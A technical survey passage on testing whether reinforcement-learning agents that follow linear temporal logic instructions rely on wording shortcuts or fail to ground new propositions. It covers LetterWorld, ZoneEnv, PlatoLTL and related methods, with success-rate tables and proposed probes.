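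## Probes for shortcuts in the wording of formulas

Swapping the order of goals on conveyor belts changes the environment, but researchers can also test an agent by changing only the formula. If the agent satisfies one formula far more often than another that specifies the same behaviour in the same layout, it is responding to something in the wording besides the meaning. Few direct tests like this exist, and the closest ones use a language simpler than LTL.

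### "Something other than copper"

León and colleagues also used their maps with reliable and deceptive instructions to test "not". Their language puts the negation sign after the object, so "copper ~" means "get something other than copper". They trained agents on instructions about 6 or 20 objects, then tested them with "not" applied to objects it had never been applied to in training. As before, an agent that follows instructions should score much higher with reliable instructions than with deceptive ones. A random walker scores 1.

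The table shows the scores for negated instructions in the crafting world and in MiniGrid, a widely used set of grid worlds. ResNet is a deeper image network than the Atari network, and the first layers of the "matched" network are designed to fit the grid's tiles.

| World and network | 6 objects: reliable | 6 objects: deceptive | 20 objects: reliable | 20 objects: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
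| Crafting, Atari | 3.82 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Crafting, ResNet | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Crafting, matched | 2.20 | 0.44 | 4.40 | 0.14 |
| MiniGrid, Atari | 2.83 | 0.44 | 2.77 | 0.34 |
| MiniGrid, ResNet | 3.02 | 2.97 | 5.05 | 0.20 |
| MiniGrid, matched | 2.01 | 0.41 | 5.03 | 0.16 |

Only the matched network followed negated instructions in all four settings. The Atari network followed them in MiniGrid but ignored them in the crafting world. León and colleagues attribute this to its image filters, which fit MiniGrid's 8-by-8-pixel tiles but not the crafting world's 9-by-9 tiles. The agent also receives its instruction as a picture in one world and through a separate input in the other, so tile size may not fully explain the difference.

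An earlier study by Hill and others (2020) suggested that an agent needs about 100 training instructions before it can apply "not" to new objects. León and colleagues trace the difference between that result and theirs to when training stops. They kept the version of each agent that did best on a separate set of validation objects. When they instead trained ResNet on 20 objects until it stopped improving, it still followed positive instructions, scoring 3.08 with reliable ones and 1.34 with deceptive ones. With negated instructions, it scored slightly higher when they were deceptive (1.61) than when they were reliable (1.18).

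León and colleagues suggest that the overtrained agent reads "copper ~" as a single word meaning every training object except copper. That reading works for all the training instructions but fails for a new object. The explanation fits the scores, but they inferred it from the agent's behaviour and did not look for it inside the network. The same shortcut would go unnoticed in LetterWorld, where an agent can meet all twelve letters after a ¬ in training and could learn "not a", "not b" and so on as twelve separate words.

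The results for "or" suggest another shortcut. In MiniGrid, the ResNet agent trained on 20 objects scored 5.03 with reliable instructions and 1.75 with deceptive ones when both objects named in the instruction were on the map. It scored 6.14 and 1.49 when only the first-named object was present, and 2.60 and 2.37 when only the second was. The agent had apparently learnt to look for the first object named and largely ignore the second, which the test with both objects could not reveal.

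León and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem. They included training episodes in which only one of the two named objects was present, because otherwise an agent that always fetched the first would always have succeeded. This precaution seems to have been insufficient here.

Agents concentrated on the positive instructions first, and could get stuck there, when the negation sign came before the object. They learnt positive and negative instructions together when it came after. León and colleagues suspect that having to tell "wood" from "wood ~" forces the network to look at the second symbol. They give no scores for this comparison.

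### A natural experiment with "always"

The best available evidence for LTL itself is Jackermeier and colleagues' separate scores for each LetterWorld formula. Some of the formulas differ in a way that is useful for testing wording, although the researchers did not design the list for that purpose. The table shows success rates for four of these formulas.

| Formula | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, full observation | GenZ-LTL, observation reduction |
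|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (a ∧ F (b ∧ … F h)), eight letters | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| G ¬l ∧ F (i ∧ F (e ∧ F (a ∧ F (k ∧ F (g ∧ F c))))) | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| G ¬(k ∨ l) ∧ F (a ∧ F (e ∧ F (i ∧ F d))) | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

LTL2Action satisfied a chain of eight letters nine times out of ten, but almost never satisfied a chain of four with "always avoid k and l" in front of it. The added clause does make the task harder, since DeepLTL, whose policy never receives the G ("always") operator as input, also fell from a success rate of 1.00 to 0.73. If LTL2Action had lost the same proportion, it would have scored about 0.66.

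One explanation is that the wording was new to the agent. In this benchmark, LTL2Action trains on templates for reaching letters in sequence, with or without letters to avoid on the way. The avoidance templates express bans with "until". LTL2Action's graph network learns an initial vector for each operator. If G never occurs in training, its vector keeps its random initial values, unless the code first rewrites G in terms of other operators.

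The other explanation is that a formula with a permanent ban never progresses to "true". A step without k or l leaves G ¬(k ∨ l) unchanged, so this part remains until the episode ends, even after the agent has visited a, e, i and d. If the program counted a success only when the formula became "true", no agent could succeed.

The scores rule out that version of the explanation. A rate of 0.02 over ten agents and 512 episodes each is about 100 successes, and there should have been none. The robot arm offers a clearer case. One of its formulas is

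(F red ∧ F green ∧ G ¬(blue ∨ yellow)) ∨ (F blue ∧ F yellow ∧ G ¬(red ∨ green)),

which cannot progress to "true" either, because both alternatives contain a permanent ban. LTL2Action satisfied it in 13 per cent of episodes, almost its best result for any formula in that world. Jackermeier and colleagues define success as satisfying the formula, and their program must therefore use some other sign of it than progression to "true".

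The problem with progression still matters in training, and it supports the first explanation, because this wording is missing from training when the method cannot reward it. Vaezipoor and colleagues give "go to red and then green, but never touch blue" as an example of what LTL can express, but an agent that did this would never earn their reward of +1, because the formula would never become "true". Training on such formulas could only punish the agent for touching blue. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* accordingly describes LTL2Action as limited to formulas that an agent can complete in finite time.

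A rough calculation suggests that adding "always avoid k and l" stopped the LTL2Action agents from carrying out a chain they could otherwise have followed, provided that an episode counts as a success once the chain is complete. In a random LetterWorld layout, the nearer copy of a letter is 2.7 moves away on average, so an agent on the shortest route crosses about 1.7 other squares per trip. An agent that followed the chain correctly but ignored the ban would avoid the forbidden letters by chance in about 54 per cent of episodes with the four-letter chain and 64 per cent with the six-letter chain. The LTL2Action agents succeeded in only 2 and 1 per cent, respectively.

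That conclusion depends on when the program counts a permanent ban as kept, which the definition of success doesn't specify. If the agent has to avoid k and l until the 75th step, it must keep moving for about 60 steps after finishing the chain. An agent that ignored the ban would probably touch a forbidden letter in that time, which would be enough to explain the low scores.

LTL2Action's agents were also poor at avoidance in general. By the same calculation, an agent that ignored every ban would succeed about 80 per cent of the time on the formula with three nested "untils", whereas LTL2Action's agents succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

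One more formula would help to separate these possibilities:

¬(k ∨ l) U (a ∧ (¬(k ∨ l) U (e ∧ (¬(k ∨ l) U (i ∧ (¬(k ∨ l) U d)))))).

This formula requires the same as the version with G until the agent completes the chain, but then it progresses to "true". If LTL2Action scored around 50 per cent on it, the "always" would be the cause of the difficulty. If it scored close to zero again, the difficulty would more likely be avoiding two letters throughout a long task.

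### Cues in a generator that can produce everything

Work on language models shows that training on a generator that covers the whole language may not be enough to fix this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. They also worked out by hand a set of weights that lets BERT solve every problem of this kind, so the network was large enough for the task.

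One of the two problem generators draws facts and rules at random, then computes which statements follow. The other first chooses which statements should be true, then draws facts and rules to match. Both can produce every problem in the space. After training on the first generator, BERT correctly answered 95.5 per cent of that generator's hardest true-or-false problems, which need six reasoning steps. It scored 57.3 per cent on equally deep problems from the second. After training on both, it scored 95.6 per cent on the mixture but 55.2 per cent on a slightly altered version of the second generator.

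BERT had relied partly on cues such as the number of rules. The more rules there are, the more statements follow from them. In the first generator's problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of those with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues then rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. Accuracy on the second generator's hardest problems rose from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent.

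Removing one cue helped but left others in place, and the number of problems that must be sampled grows quickly with the number of cues removed together. Balancing a single combination of three cues would have required sampling at least 55.6 times as many problems.

An agent in LetterWorld cannot exploit a count in this way, because knowing that a formula is long does not tell it which letter to visit. It has to use cues about the roles of letters, for example that a letter after a ¬ is never a goal. Researchers could still easily apply the same method by keeping the space of formulas the same, changing only how often each kind occurs, and checking whether success falls by more than the difficulty of the new mixture explains.

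### Equivalent formulas in different words

The simplest probe gives the agent two formulas with the same meaning, such as

¬a U b and F b ∧ ¬(¬b U a).

The second formula requires the agent to reach b and forbids it from touching a before then. In LetterWorld, a and b are never true together, so the same sequences satisfy both formulas. A blank square leaves both formulas unchanged, b makes both true and a makes both false, so the rewards are also the same at every step.

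An agent that follows the meaning should succeed equally often with both formulas. If it relies on a shortcut instead, the kind of failure can help identify which one. An agent that avoids any letter directly after a ¬ will satisfy the first formula, but in the second it will avoid b and run out of time. An agent that reads only F b will sometimes walk across a.

The second formula has a ¬ in front of a bracket, which LTL2Action's agent may never have seen, so the agent could fail just because the construction is unfamiliar. It is sensible to begin with milder changes, such as reordering. The formulas (¬a U b) ∧ (¬c U d) and (¬c U d) ∧ (¬a U b) differ only in the order of their parts, and the avoidance grammar produces both, so the agent has had every opportunity to learn that this order is irrelevant. It can still treat them differently, because its graph network uses different connections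 for the left and right sides of an operator.

Most other designs pass this probe more or less by construction. GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL, StructLTL, GenZ-LTL and RAD-embeddings all turn the formula into an automaton before the policy receives any input. For example, GenZ-LTL's policy should receive "reach b, avoid a" for both wordings of "b before a". StructLTL also rewrites the events on each transition as the shortest possible Boolean condition, which removes differences such as a ∨ b versus b ∨ a.

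SemLTL puts the formula into a standard form before building its automaton. According to Jackermeier and colleagues, states with the same meaning then receive the same labels, even in different automata.

The guarantee is incomplete because a translator may build an automaton with unnecessary states for one of two equivalent formulas, even though both automata must accept the same sequences. Unlike deterministic finite automata, limit-deterministic Büchi automata are not guaranteed to have a unique smallest version. An awkward wording can therefore add candidate plans to the search, and the value function might lead the agent to choose a worse one.

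For someone who wants a dependable robot, an agent that passes by construction is as good as one that learned to pass, and perhaps better. Passing by construction shows that the translator preserves the formula's meaning, but it gives no information about the network, because the network receives the same input twice and can hardly respond differently.

### A letter that is first forbidden and then required

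A matched pair can show whether an agent has picked up the habit of treating every ban as permanent:

¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) and ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U a)).

The formulas differ in one letter, and the last trip is equally long in both when averaged over random layouts. An agent that stops applying a ban when it ends should therefore do equally well on both formulas. An agent that treats bans as permanent will satisfy the first, but in the second it will reach b without touching a and then wander until time runs out. A high rate of timeouts after b, with few violations, would indicate this error.

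This pair is stricter for LTL2Action than the shorter formula ¬a U (b ∧ F a), where progression removes the ¬ as soon as the agent reaches b. In the second formula of the new pair, progression leaves

(¬c U a) ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U a))).

The right-hand alternative is the usual second chance and still contains ¬a, so an agent that avoids whatever is currently negated would stay away from a and fail.

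Three of Jaxolotl's ten finite-horizon formulas for the robot arm forbid a colour and later require it. DeepLTL satisfied one of them, (¬pink U cyan) ∧ F (pink ∧ F red), in 62 per cent of episodes and the other two in 54 and 35 per cent. Its average for all ten was 51 per cent. The formula with the lowest of the three scores is a long chain of bans, which would be hard even if no colour changed roles. None of the three has a matched formula without the role change, so these scores do not show whether the change made the task harder. DeepLTL had an advantage on these formulas because code gives its policy the colours to avoid at each step.

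### The same letters in another order

An agent that only registers which letters occur can be hard to catch in LetterWorld. If it visits a, b and then a again, it satisfies both F (a ∧ F b) and F (b ∧ F a), and only its speed suffers. A better pair makes the wrong order a violation:

(¬b U a) ∧ F b and (¬a U b) ∧ F a.

One formula requires a and then b, with no b before a. The other swaps a and b, so both contain the same letters and operators. Suppose the agent meets each formula equally often, in the same layouts, and moves without errors.

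| What the agent goes by | First formula | Second formula | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning | Visits a, then b | Visits b, then a | 100% |
| Which letters occur | Same route for both | Same route for both | At most 50% |
| The order in which letters appear in the text | Goes to b and breaks the ban | Goes to a and breaks the ban | 0% |
| Permanent bans | Reaches a, then avoids b | Reaches b, then avoids a | 0%, by timeout |

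Telling the last two rows apart takes the violation rate as well as the success rate. Each formula both forbids and requires a letter, so the pair isolates the effect of order only in agents that have already passed the probe for changing roles.

Methods that use a search should pass, because a program works out the order. If one failed, the cause might be its value function, which could give a higher value to a plan that looks short but is hard to carry out.

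### Combinations held out of training

The probes so far work on agents that already exist. Retraining allows a more controlled test, in which researchers decide exactly what is new. They might train one agent on formulas of three kinds:

- two "untils" joined by ∧, such as (¬a U b) ∧ (¬c U d)
- two "eventuallys" joined by ∧, such as F b ∧ F d
- one of each, such as (¬a U b) ∧ F d

A second agent would train on the first two kinds only. Both agents would see the same number of formulas, and each letter and operator would occur equally often in their training sets. The test would use new formulas of the third kind.

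If the second agent has learnt what each operator contributes, it should do about as well as the first on the mixed formulas. If it has learnt each training pattern as a whole, it should match the first agent on those patterns but do worse on the mixed formulas. It might look for a ban to go with d, or ignore a. The comparison controls for length, letters and steering, since both agents face the same formulas in the same layouts. Each version also needs several training runs.

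This differs from the accident with G, where LTL2Action probably had no experience of "always" and so no way to learn what it means. Here every symbol is familiar and only the combination is new.

Several language datasets use the same idea. In SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018), a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, the network sees "jump" only as a single-word command in training and is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". In gSCAN, an agent carries out commands in a grid world, and some test targets have a combination of colour and shape that no training target had. In CFQ, a network turns questions into database queries, and the training and test data contain the same elements at similar frequencies but in very different combinations. CFQ's way of splitting the data is the most useful for LTL, because a careless split could easily change the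 frequency of U or the average formula length along with the combination under study.

The tasks to withhold depend on what a method trains on. For LTL2Action and SemLTL, researchers can withhold combinations of operators. For DeepLTL and StructLTL, they could withhold every sequence in which a forbidden letter becomes the next goal. For GenZ-LTL, they could withhold certain pairs, such as "reach a while avoiding b", but this would have no effect with observation reduction, because the policy practises the same situation with other letters. Jaxolotl draws all training tasks beforehand, so most of these experiments would only require filtering a list.

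### When a shortcut does no harm

One could object that a shortcut is not a fault if it produces the right behaviour on every task the agent will receive. An agent that only gets formulas without repeated letters loses only some speed by treating bans as permanent. People also rely on rules of thumb, and warehouse robots are trained for their jobs rather than for logic in general.

The objection holds when someone controls which formulas reach the agent and knows where the shortcut stops working. Both conditions can easily fail. Jackermeier and colleagues suggest that LTL agents could serve people who give instructions in ordinary language, which another program would translate into formulas. Two translation programs could reasonably produce differently worded formulas for "don't go to a before b", and the user would never see which one the agent received.

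Putting every formula into a standard form before the agent reads it is a simple way to remove differences in wording, so a failure on the first probe would hardly matter in practice. Rewording cannot remove changes of role, because they are part of the task. For example, the ordinary instruction "Stay away from the charging point until you have delivered the parcel, then go and charge" forbids a place that it later requires.

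### Misreading or bad steering

A failure on any of these probes could also result from poor control. An agent may interpret the formula correctly and still fail to reach *a*, particularly if it controls a robot that slides or an arm with seven joints. Matched pairs reduce this problem, and scoring each subgoal separately reduces it further.

In the earlier example, ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U a)), the simulator can save the situation when the agent reaches b, including its position, speed and remaining steps. The researchers then run the episode twice from that point, once with what progression leaves of the original formula and once with the plain instruction ¬c U a. The layout and the next goal are the same in both runs, and the leftover formula is if anything more lenient, since it offers a second chance. If the agent reaches a only with the plain instruction, it can steer well enough and failed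 in the other run because of the wording.

The same measurements give an expected score for the whole task. If an agent satisfies ¬a U b in 98 per cent of episodes and then, from b, satisfies ¬c U a in 97 per cent, it should complete both about 95 per cent of the time, provided that it has no trouble combining them. A score of 93 per cent would be unremarkable, but a score of 40 per cent, with nearly all the failures in the second part, would suggest that the agent had misread the formula.

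DeepLTL, StructLTL and GenZ-LTL already detect when the automaton changes state, so their code can divide each episode into attempts at single subgoals and record whether each attempt ended in success, a violation or a timeout. Researchers can then compare an agent's results on "reach a, avoid c" within a longer task with its results on the same subgoal alone.

Some scores are impossible to interpret without such figures. LTL2Action satisfied the formula about pink and cyan in 7 per cent of episodes, but it did poorly on every formula in that world. It never scored above 14 per cent, and its score on the plain sequence of eight colours rounded to zero. The 7 per cent therefore may not reflect a specific failure to account for the end of the ban on pink.

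## Tests with new propositions and altered worlds

An agent can interpret a formula correctly and still fail because it has not learnt what one of the propositions refers to. The tests described so far used letters and colours the agents knew from training. Other experiments keep the logic familiar but introduce new propositions or change the world in which the agent acts.

### Letters the agent has never met

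Vaezipoor and colleagues ran a small test with unseen letters, using random vectors to represent the letters. Their agent's average return was 0.667 when half the letters were new and 0.607 when all were new. An agent that moved at random averaged −0.374. The average can be negative only if some formulas forbid letters, so the agent had to avoid new letters as well as find them.

On new avoidance formulas with familiar letters, the same kind of agent had a total reward of 0.98 and a discounted return of 0.66. Unfamiliar letters therefore barely lowered its score if the figures for new letters are discounted returns, but lowered it by about a third if they are total rewards. In either case, the agent did far better than random.

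LTL2Action's usual encoding would not allow this test. In LetterWorld, each letter has its own layer of the grid and, in the formula, its own position in a one-hot encoding, a list of zeros with a single one. A thirteenth letter has neither. A programmer could reserve a spare layer and position, but they would contain only zeros throughout training. The weights on an input that is always zero never change, so they would still have their random starting values when the new letter appeared.

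With random vectors, every letter uses all the positions, and training adjusts all the weights. If the same vector marks a letter in the formula and on the grid, the network can learn the general rule of going to the square whose vector matches the one in the formula. Matching is easy because random vectors rarely resemble each other. For vectors of length 1 with 32 components, the dot product of a vector with itself is 1, while that of two different vectors is typically within about 0.18 of zero.

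Random vectors allow the network to learn the matching rule but don't force it to. An agent trained on the same twelve vectors throughout could memorise what to do for each, as it could with one-hot codes. Drawing new vectors in every episode would prevent this, because the agent could then find the right square only by comparing vectors.

### Colours and places as numbers

A random vector identifies a letter but says nothing about it. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, use numbers that describe what a proposition refers to. They build propositions from predicates, which are conditions with blanks for numbers. For example, at(r, g, b) is true when the robot is in a zone whose colour is close to the given mixture of red, green and blue, with each component between 0 and 1. The formula

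¬at(0.9, 0.1, 0.1) U at(0.1, 0.2, 0.9)

asks the robot to reach a blue zone without first entering a red one. Once the numbers are fixed, each predicate is an ordinary proposition, so the same translator can build the automaton.

PlatoLTL changes how the policy represents propositions. StructLTL, the method that Cloete and colleagues extend, learns a separate list of 32 numbers for each proposition. PlatoLTL instead trains a small network for each predicate, which computes the list from the predicate's parameters. For a predicate with three parameters, this network has 1,184 weights. The simplest alternative is to divide each colour component into 11 bins and learn a list for every combination, which takes 11³ × 32 = 42,592 numbers. With bins, practice with one shade of blue improves the list for a neighbouring shade only if both fall into the same bin, whereas in PlatoLTL all shades share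 the same weights.

The agent also needs sensors that can register a new colour. In the standard ZoneEnv, each colour has its own lidar readings, so the agent could not detect a fifth colour. In Go1RGBZoneEnv, which Cloete and colleagues derived from ZoneEnv, a single lidar covers 32 directions and gives the colour of the nearest zone in each. The arena has the usual eight zones in four colours, but the program draws new colours for every episode. A zone matches a colour in the formula if its own colour is within a distance of 0.25, and the four colours are at least 0.7 apart, so no zone can match two of them. The robot is a simulated four-legged Go1. The policy sets its forward speed and turning rate, and a pretrained controller moves the legs.

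FalloutWorld extends LetterWorld to a grid of 21 by 21 cells, each with a radiation level between 0 and 1. It has two predicates:

- loc(x, y) is true when the agent is in that cell.
- rad(η) is true when the radiation in the agent's cell is at least η, where η lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

The agent sees its own position and the radiation field, but nothing marks the target cells, so it has to learn from reward where the coordinates in the formula are. The formula also determines which cells are forbidden. A cell with a radiation level of 0.5 is safe under G ¬rad(0.7) but forbidden under G ¬rad(0.4). The program places patches just below the threshold as decoys, so the agent can't just avoid every patch that stands out. As in LetterWorld, the agent can always reach the targets without entering forbidden cells, because the program clears a corridor with radiation below the threshold to every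 target if none exists.

### Results with fresh parameters

Cloete and colleagues compared PlatoLTL with three other ways of handling the parameters, all built on StructLTL:

- Discretize sorts the parameters into bins and learns a list for each bin.
- Concatenate adds the parameters to the agent's observation.
- SIAMS, a method by Hatanaka and others (2025), uses the parameters to rescale the network's encoding of the observation.

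The evaluation of PlatoLTL used ten trained agents per method and 512 episodes for each finite-horizon formula. PlatoLTL satisfied the Go1RGBZoneEnv formulas in 94.9 to 99.7 per cent of episodes and the FalloutWorld formulas in 85.5 to 99.9 per cent.

The other methods generally did much worse than PlatoLTL, but the gap depended on the formula. On one formula for Go1RGBZoneEnv, PlatoLTL succeeded in 99.0 per cent of episodes and Discretize in 72.4 per cent, while Concatenate and SIAMS were both above 96 per cent. On another, PlatoLTL succeeded in 94.9 per cent and Discretize in only 3.1 per cent. Results were similar on infinite-horizon tasks in the same world. Over the four tasks that require the robot to reach a zone and stay there, PlatoLTL averaged 813 visits to accepting states, against 266 for Concatenate, 31 for SIAMS and 19 for Discretize.

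Concatenate and SIAMS receive the exact colours, but through a different input from the subgoals. The sequence of subgoals contains placeholders such as "colour 1" and "colour 2", and the numbers for these colours come with the observation. The network has to learn which numbers belong to which placeholder, and this becomes harder when several colours matter at once. PlatoLTL instead puts the numbers in the description of the subgoal.

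Discretize came closest to PlatoLTL in FalloutWorld. It has only 441 locations to learn there, compared with 1,331 colours in Go1RGBZoneEnv, and it loses no precision because each location bin is exactly one cell. Even so, it averaged 3.8 visits on one of the recurring tasks, while PlatoLTL averaged 10.0.

### New numbers in a familiar range

Go1RGBZoneEnv draws training and test colours at random in the same way, so the test propositions are new only in the sense that their exact colours almost certainly did not occur in training. Training lasts 100 million steps, with at most 1,000 per episode, so an agent trains in at least 100,000 episodes. If each episode supplied just one colour, spread evenly over the range, a random test colour would typically be about 0.01 away from a training colour, well within the matching tolerance of 0.25. PlatoLTL therefore only has to interpolate between colours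 it has trained on many times.

The design aims for interpolation, and the failure of Discretize shows that this doesn't come automatically. But interpolation is weaker evidence of generalisation than success on a colour unlike any in training. Researchers could test for the latter by removing all reddish colours from the training draw and then asking for red. In FalloutWorld, they could withhold one corner of the grid as a target while still letting the agent walk through it.

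To examine what the networks had learnt, Cloete and colleagues also computed the lists for 1,024 examples of each predicate and measured how many independent directions the lists varied in. If λᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the effective number of directions is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 3 if it is spread evenly over three directions.

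They did this for FrankaCubesEnv, another of their worlds, where a robot arm moves coloured cubes. The result was 2.6 for the predicate on the gripper's position and 2.5 for the one on the held cube's colour, both close to the three parameters each predicate has. The agents had apparently learnt a smooth map of positions and colours.

One group of agents in FrankaCubesEnv was an exception. They hardly ever picked up the right cube, and their value for the colour predicate was 1.1. Their lists varied mainly with the colour's lightness. Cloete and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents had never learnt the tasks that involve holding a cube. Every formula about cubes included colours, but without success the agents had little reason to tell them apart.

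### Finding the reward in the first place

Those agents failed because they had almost no successes to learn from. A task in FrankaCubesEnv may require the gripper to hold a particular cube at a particular position and angle, which an untrained agent will practically never do by accident. PlatoLTL's success rates there were close to zero until Cloete and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the subgoal.

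The extra reward comes from a function Φ that is high when the agent is close to what it should reach and low when it is close to what it should avoid. At each step, the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after the step and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is set to zero at the end of the episode, the discounted sum of these rewards cancels to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't influence this value, so the extra reward makes the best policy easier to find without changing it.

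| World | What the predicates describe | Success rates, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Go1RGBZoneEnv | Colour of a zone | 94.9–99.7 |
| FalloutWorld | A cell, a radiation threshold | 85.5–99.9 |
| X2DronesEnv, with hints | Position of either of two drones | 84.4–96.2 |
| FrankaCubesEnv, with hints | Position and angle of the gripper, colour of the held cube | 75.7–97.1 |

The hints made little difference in Go1RGBZoneEnv and FalloutWorld, where agents find rewards easily.

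FrankaCubesEnv also requires an order that the formula doesn't state. To satisfy "hold the red cube and be at position p", the arm has to fetch the cube before it goes to p. A simple measure of closeness, based on whichever condition is further from being met, draws the gripper towards a point between the cube and p. Cloete and colleagues therefore mark "holding a cube" by hand as a condition that persists while the agent works on others. Their code gives hints about that condition first, so the agent is given the order but still has to learn the movements.

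### New colours and other zones for GenZ-LTL

GenZ-LTL handles new colours through observation reduction, which relabels them as "reach" or "avoid" before the policy receives them. *One Subgoal at a Time* tests the method in ZoneEnv with six more colours and with different sizes and numbers of zones.

The design largely determines the result of the colour test. Suppose the agent trained on yellow, blue, green and magenta, and its subgoal is now "reach red, avoid cyan". If the red and cyan zones are laid out like the old ones, the policy receives the same kind of readings as it did for "reach blue, avoid green". Its success rate should stay the same apart from chance, and a drop would suggest a mistake in the code that selects the readings. The test confirms that the relabelling works, but it does not give the policy a new kind of input.

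The sensors for different propositions can differ, as long as someone knows how and can correct for it. In an example from *One Subgoal at a Time*, the lidar for green is rotated by 180 degrees relative to the one for blue, and a programmer who knows this can reorder the readings before the policy receives them. The paper also notes that an agent with only a sensor for blue could not learn to find randomly placed green regions. The new colours in the test therefore need working sensors and code that connects each sensor to the name of its colour.

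Changing the size of a zone affects the policy in a way that depends on what the lidar measures. If it measures the distance to the nearest edge of a zone, the robot can keep the same margin whatever the size. If it measures the distance to the centre, as in Go1RGBZoneEnv, a large zone and a small one produce the same reading. A robot that has learnt to pass 0.5 metres from the centre of a zone with a radius of 0.4 metres would then cut through a zone with a radius of 0.6 metres.

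Enlarging the zones can also close the gaps between them. At the standard spacing, the narrowest gap disappears when the radius reaches 0.55 metres. Neighbouring zones could then form a wall, and the robot would have to choose a route around it.

Adding zones of the target colour shortens the robot's trip, while adding forbidden zones crowds its route. In the standard world, the robot never has to avoid more than six zones at once, two in each of the three other colours. With ten forbidden zones, observation reduction would keep the number of readings the same, but their pattern could be unlike anything in training. A failure would then be in navigation, since the policy's input would still identify exactly which zones to avoid.

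### The same formulas with a larger vocabulary

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary size using the robot arm in FrankaZoneEnv. They increased the number of propositions in training but kept the test formulas the same. Every method got worse as the vocabulary grew, except GenZ-LTL with observation reduction. StructLTL was the best of the general methods with up to nine propositions, but its success rate dropped sharply beyond that.

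Longer or more complicated instructions can't have caused the decline, because the formulas didn't change. The extra spheres didn't make the tasks infeasible either, since GenZ-LTL still completed them. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute the decline to the need to tie each proposition to its own part of the observation. The arm's observation lists every sphere, and the numbers for the red one are always in the same positions. The agent must learn that "red" in its subgoal refers to those positions, "green" to others, and so on for each colour. Adding spheres increased the number of these connections that the network had to learn.

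The general methods have no built-in knowledge that all the colours work in the same way, as a person would recognise. An agent that has learnt to find eight colours therefore has to learn the ninth largely from scratch. As colours are added, each one appears in a smaller share of the training tasks. The number of possible subgoals with one colour to reach and any selection of the others to avoid also rises, from 32 with four colours to 2,304 with nine.

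StructLTL may have declined so steeply partly because it was trained in stages. If a larger vocabulary keeps an agent's success rate just below the threshold for the next stage, the agent may hardly practise long tasks. A small weakness in finding colours would then look like an inability to follow sequences.

Observation reduction avoids the problem because code looks up the numbers for the target sphere, so the policy has to learn only one connection, however many colours there are. But a programmer has to specify that "red" refers to the red sphere.

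Such code is not always possible. According to Cloete and colleagues, the relabelling would not work in any of their four worlds. In FalloutWorld, for example, no sensor reading corresponds to the cell (3, 7), so there is nothing to relabel as "reach". PlatoLTL requires less human input because it learns what the parameters mean, but a person still has to choose predicates whose parameters describe something relevant. If a predicate numbered the colours from 1 to 1,000 in random order, there would be no reason for the network to treat neighbouring numbers alike. Random vectors also require a shared code, because a letter must have the same vector in the formula and on the grid.

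### Learning the labels together with the policy

All these experiments assume that the labelling function is known and always correct. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call this assumption unrealistic and drop it. They use the same experience to train a policy for many LTL tasks and a symbol grounder, which learns to detect from raw observations which propositions are true. An agent with the true labelling function serves as the upper bound, so the difference between the two agents measures how much performance is lost by having to learn the labels.

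A detector's small errors can add up over an episode. Suppose an agent must keep to ¬a U b for 200 steps, and the detector wrongly reports a with probability 0.1 per cent at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. At 1 per cent per step, it is 87 per cent. A false alarm ends this task, but under G F a the same error would only count a visit that the agent didn't make. The accuracy the agent needs therefore depends on the operators in its instructions.

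New formulas can also expose errors that did no harm in training. For example, a detector might learn to recognise that a or b is true without learning to tell which. If the training formulas always mention the two together, as in F (a ∨ b), the mistake will not affect the agent's rewards. The new formula ¬a U b requires telling them apart, so the agent would fail a test on it even if its policy handles "until" perfectly.

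Learning from shared experience creates another risk, because the policy determines which examples the detector gets. An agent that learns early to avoid places where proposition *a* holds will rarely visit them again, so its detector may remain unreliable there. A later formula that requires *a* would then be harder to satisfy than it looks. The training tasks would have to send the agent to every kind of place often enough, and in enough different roles, for the detector to learn to tell them apart.

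### Logic or reference

To find out why an agent with a learned detector fails on a new formula, researchers can run it again with the true labels. If it now succeeds, the detector was at fault. If it still fails, they can keep the true labels and replace the new propositions with familiar ones in the same template. Success would then mean that the agent can handle the formula's structure but hasn't learned what the new propositions refer to. If the agent fails this test too, but can reach each subgoal when given them one at a time, it has trouble with the logic.

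By this standard, the decline in FrankaZoneEnv is a failure of reference, because the formulas stayed the same and code that linked the words to the right readings was enough to prevent it. The poor results of Discretize in Go1RGBZoneEnv are also a failure of reference, since PlatoLTL used the same translator and processed sequences the same way. The near-zero scores in FrankaCubesEnv before the hints were mainly a failure of exploration, and trouble with larger zones would be a failure of control.

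The best candidate for a failure of logic is still LTL2Action's sharp drop in performance on formulas with unfamiliar structure in LetterWorld, since all the letters had appeared in its training. In the test with random vectors, the same design performed reasonably well on letters that had not appeared in training.
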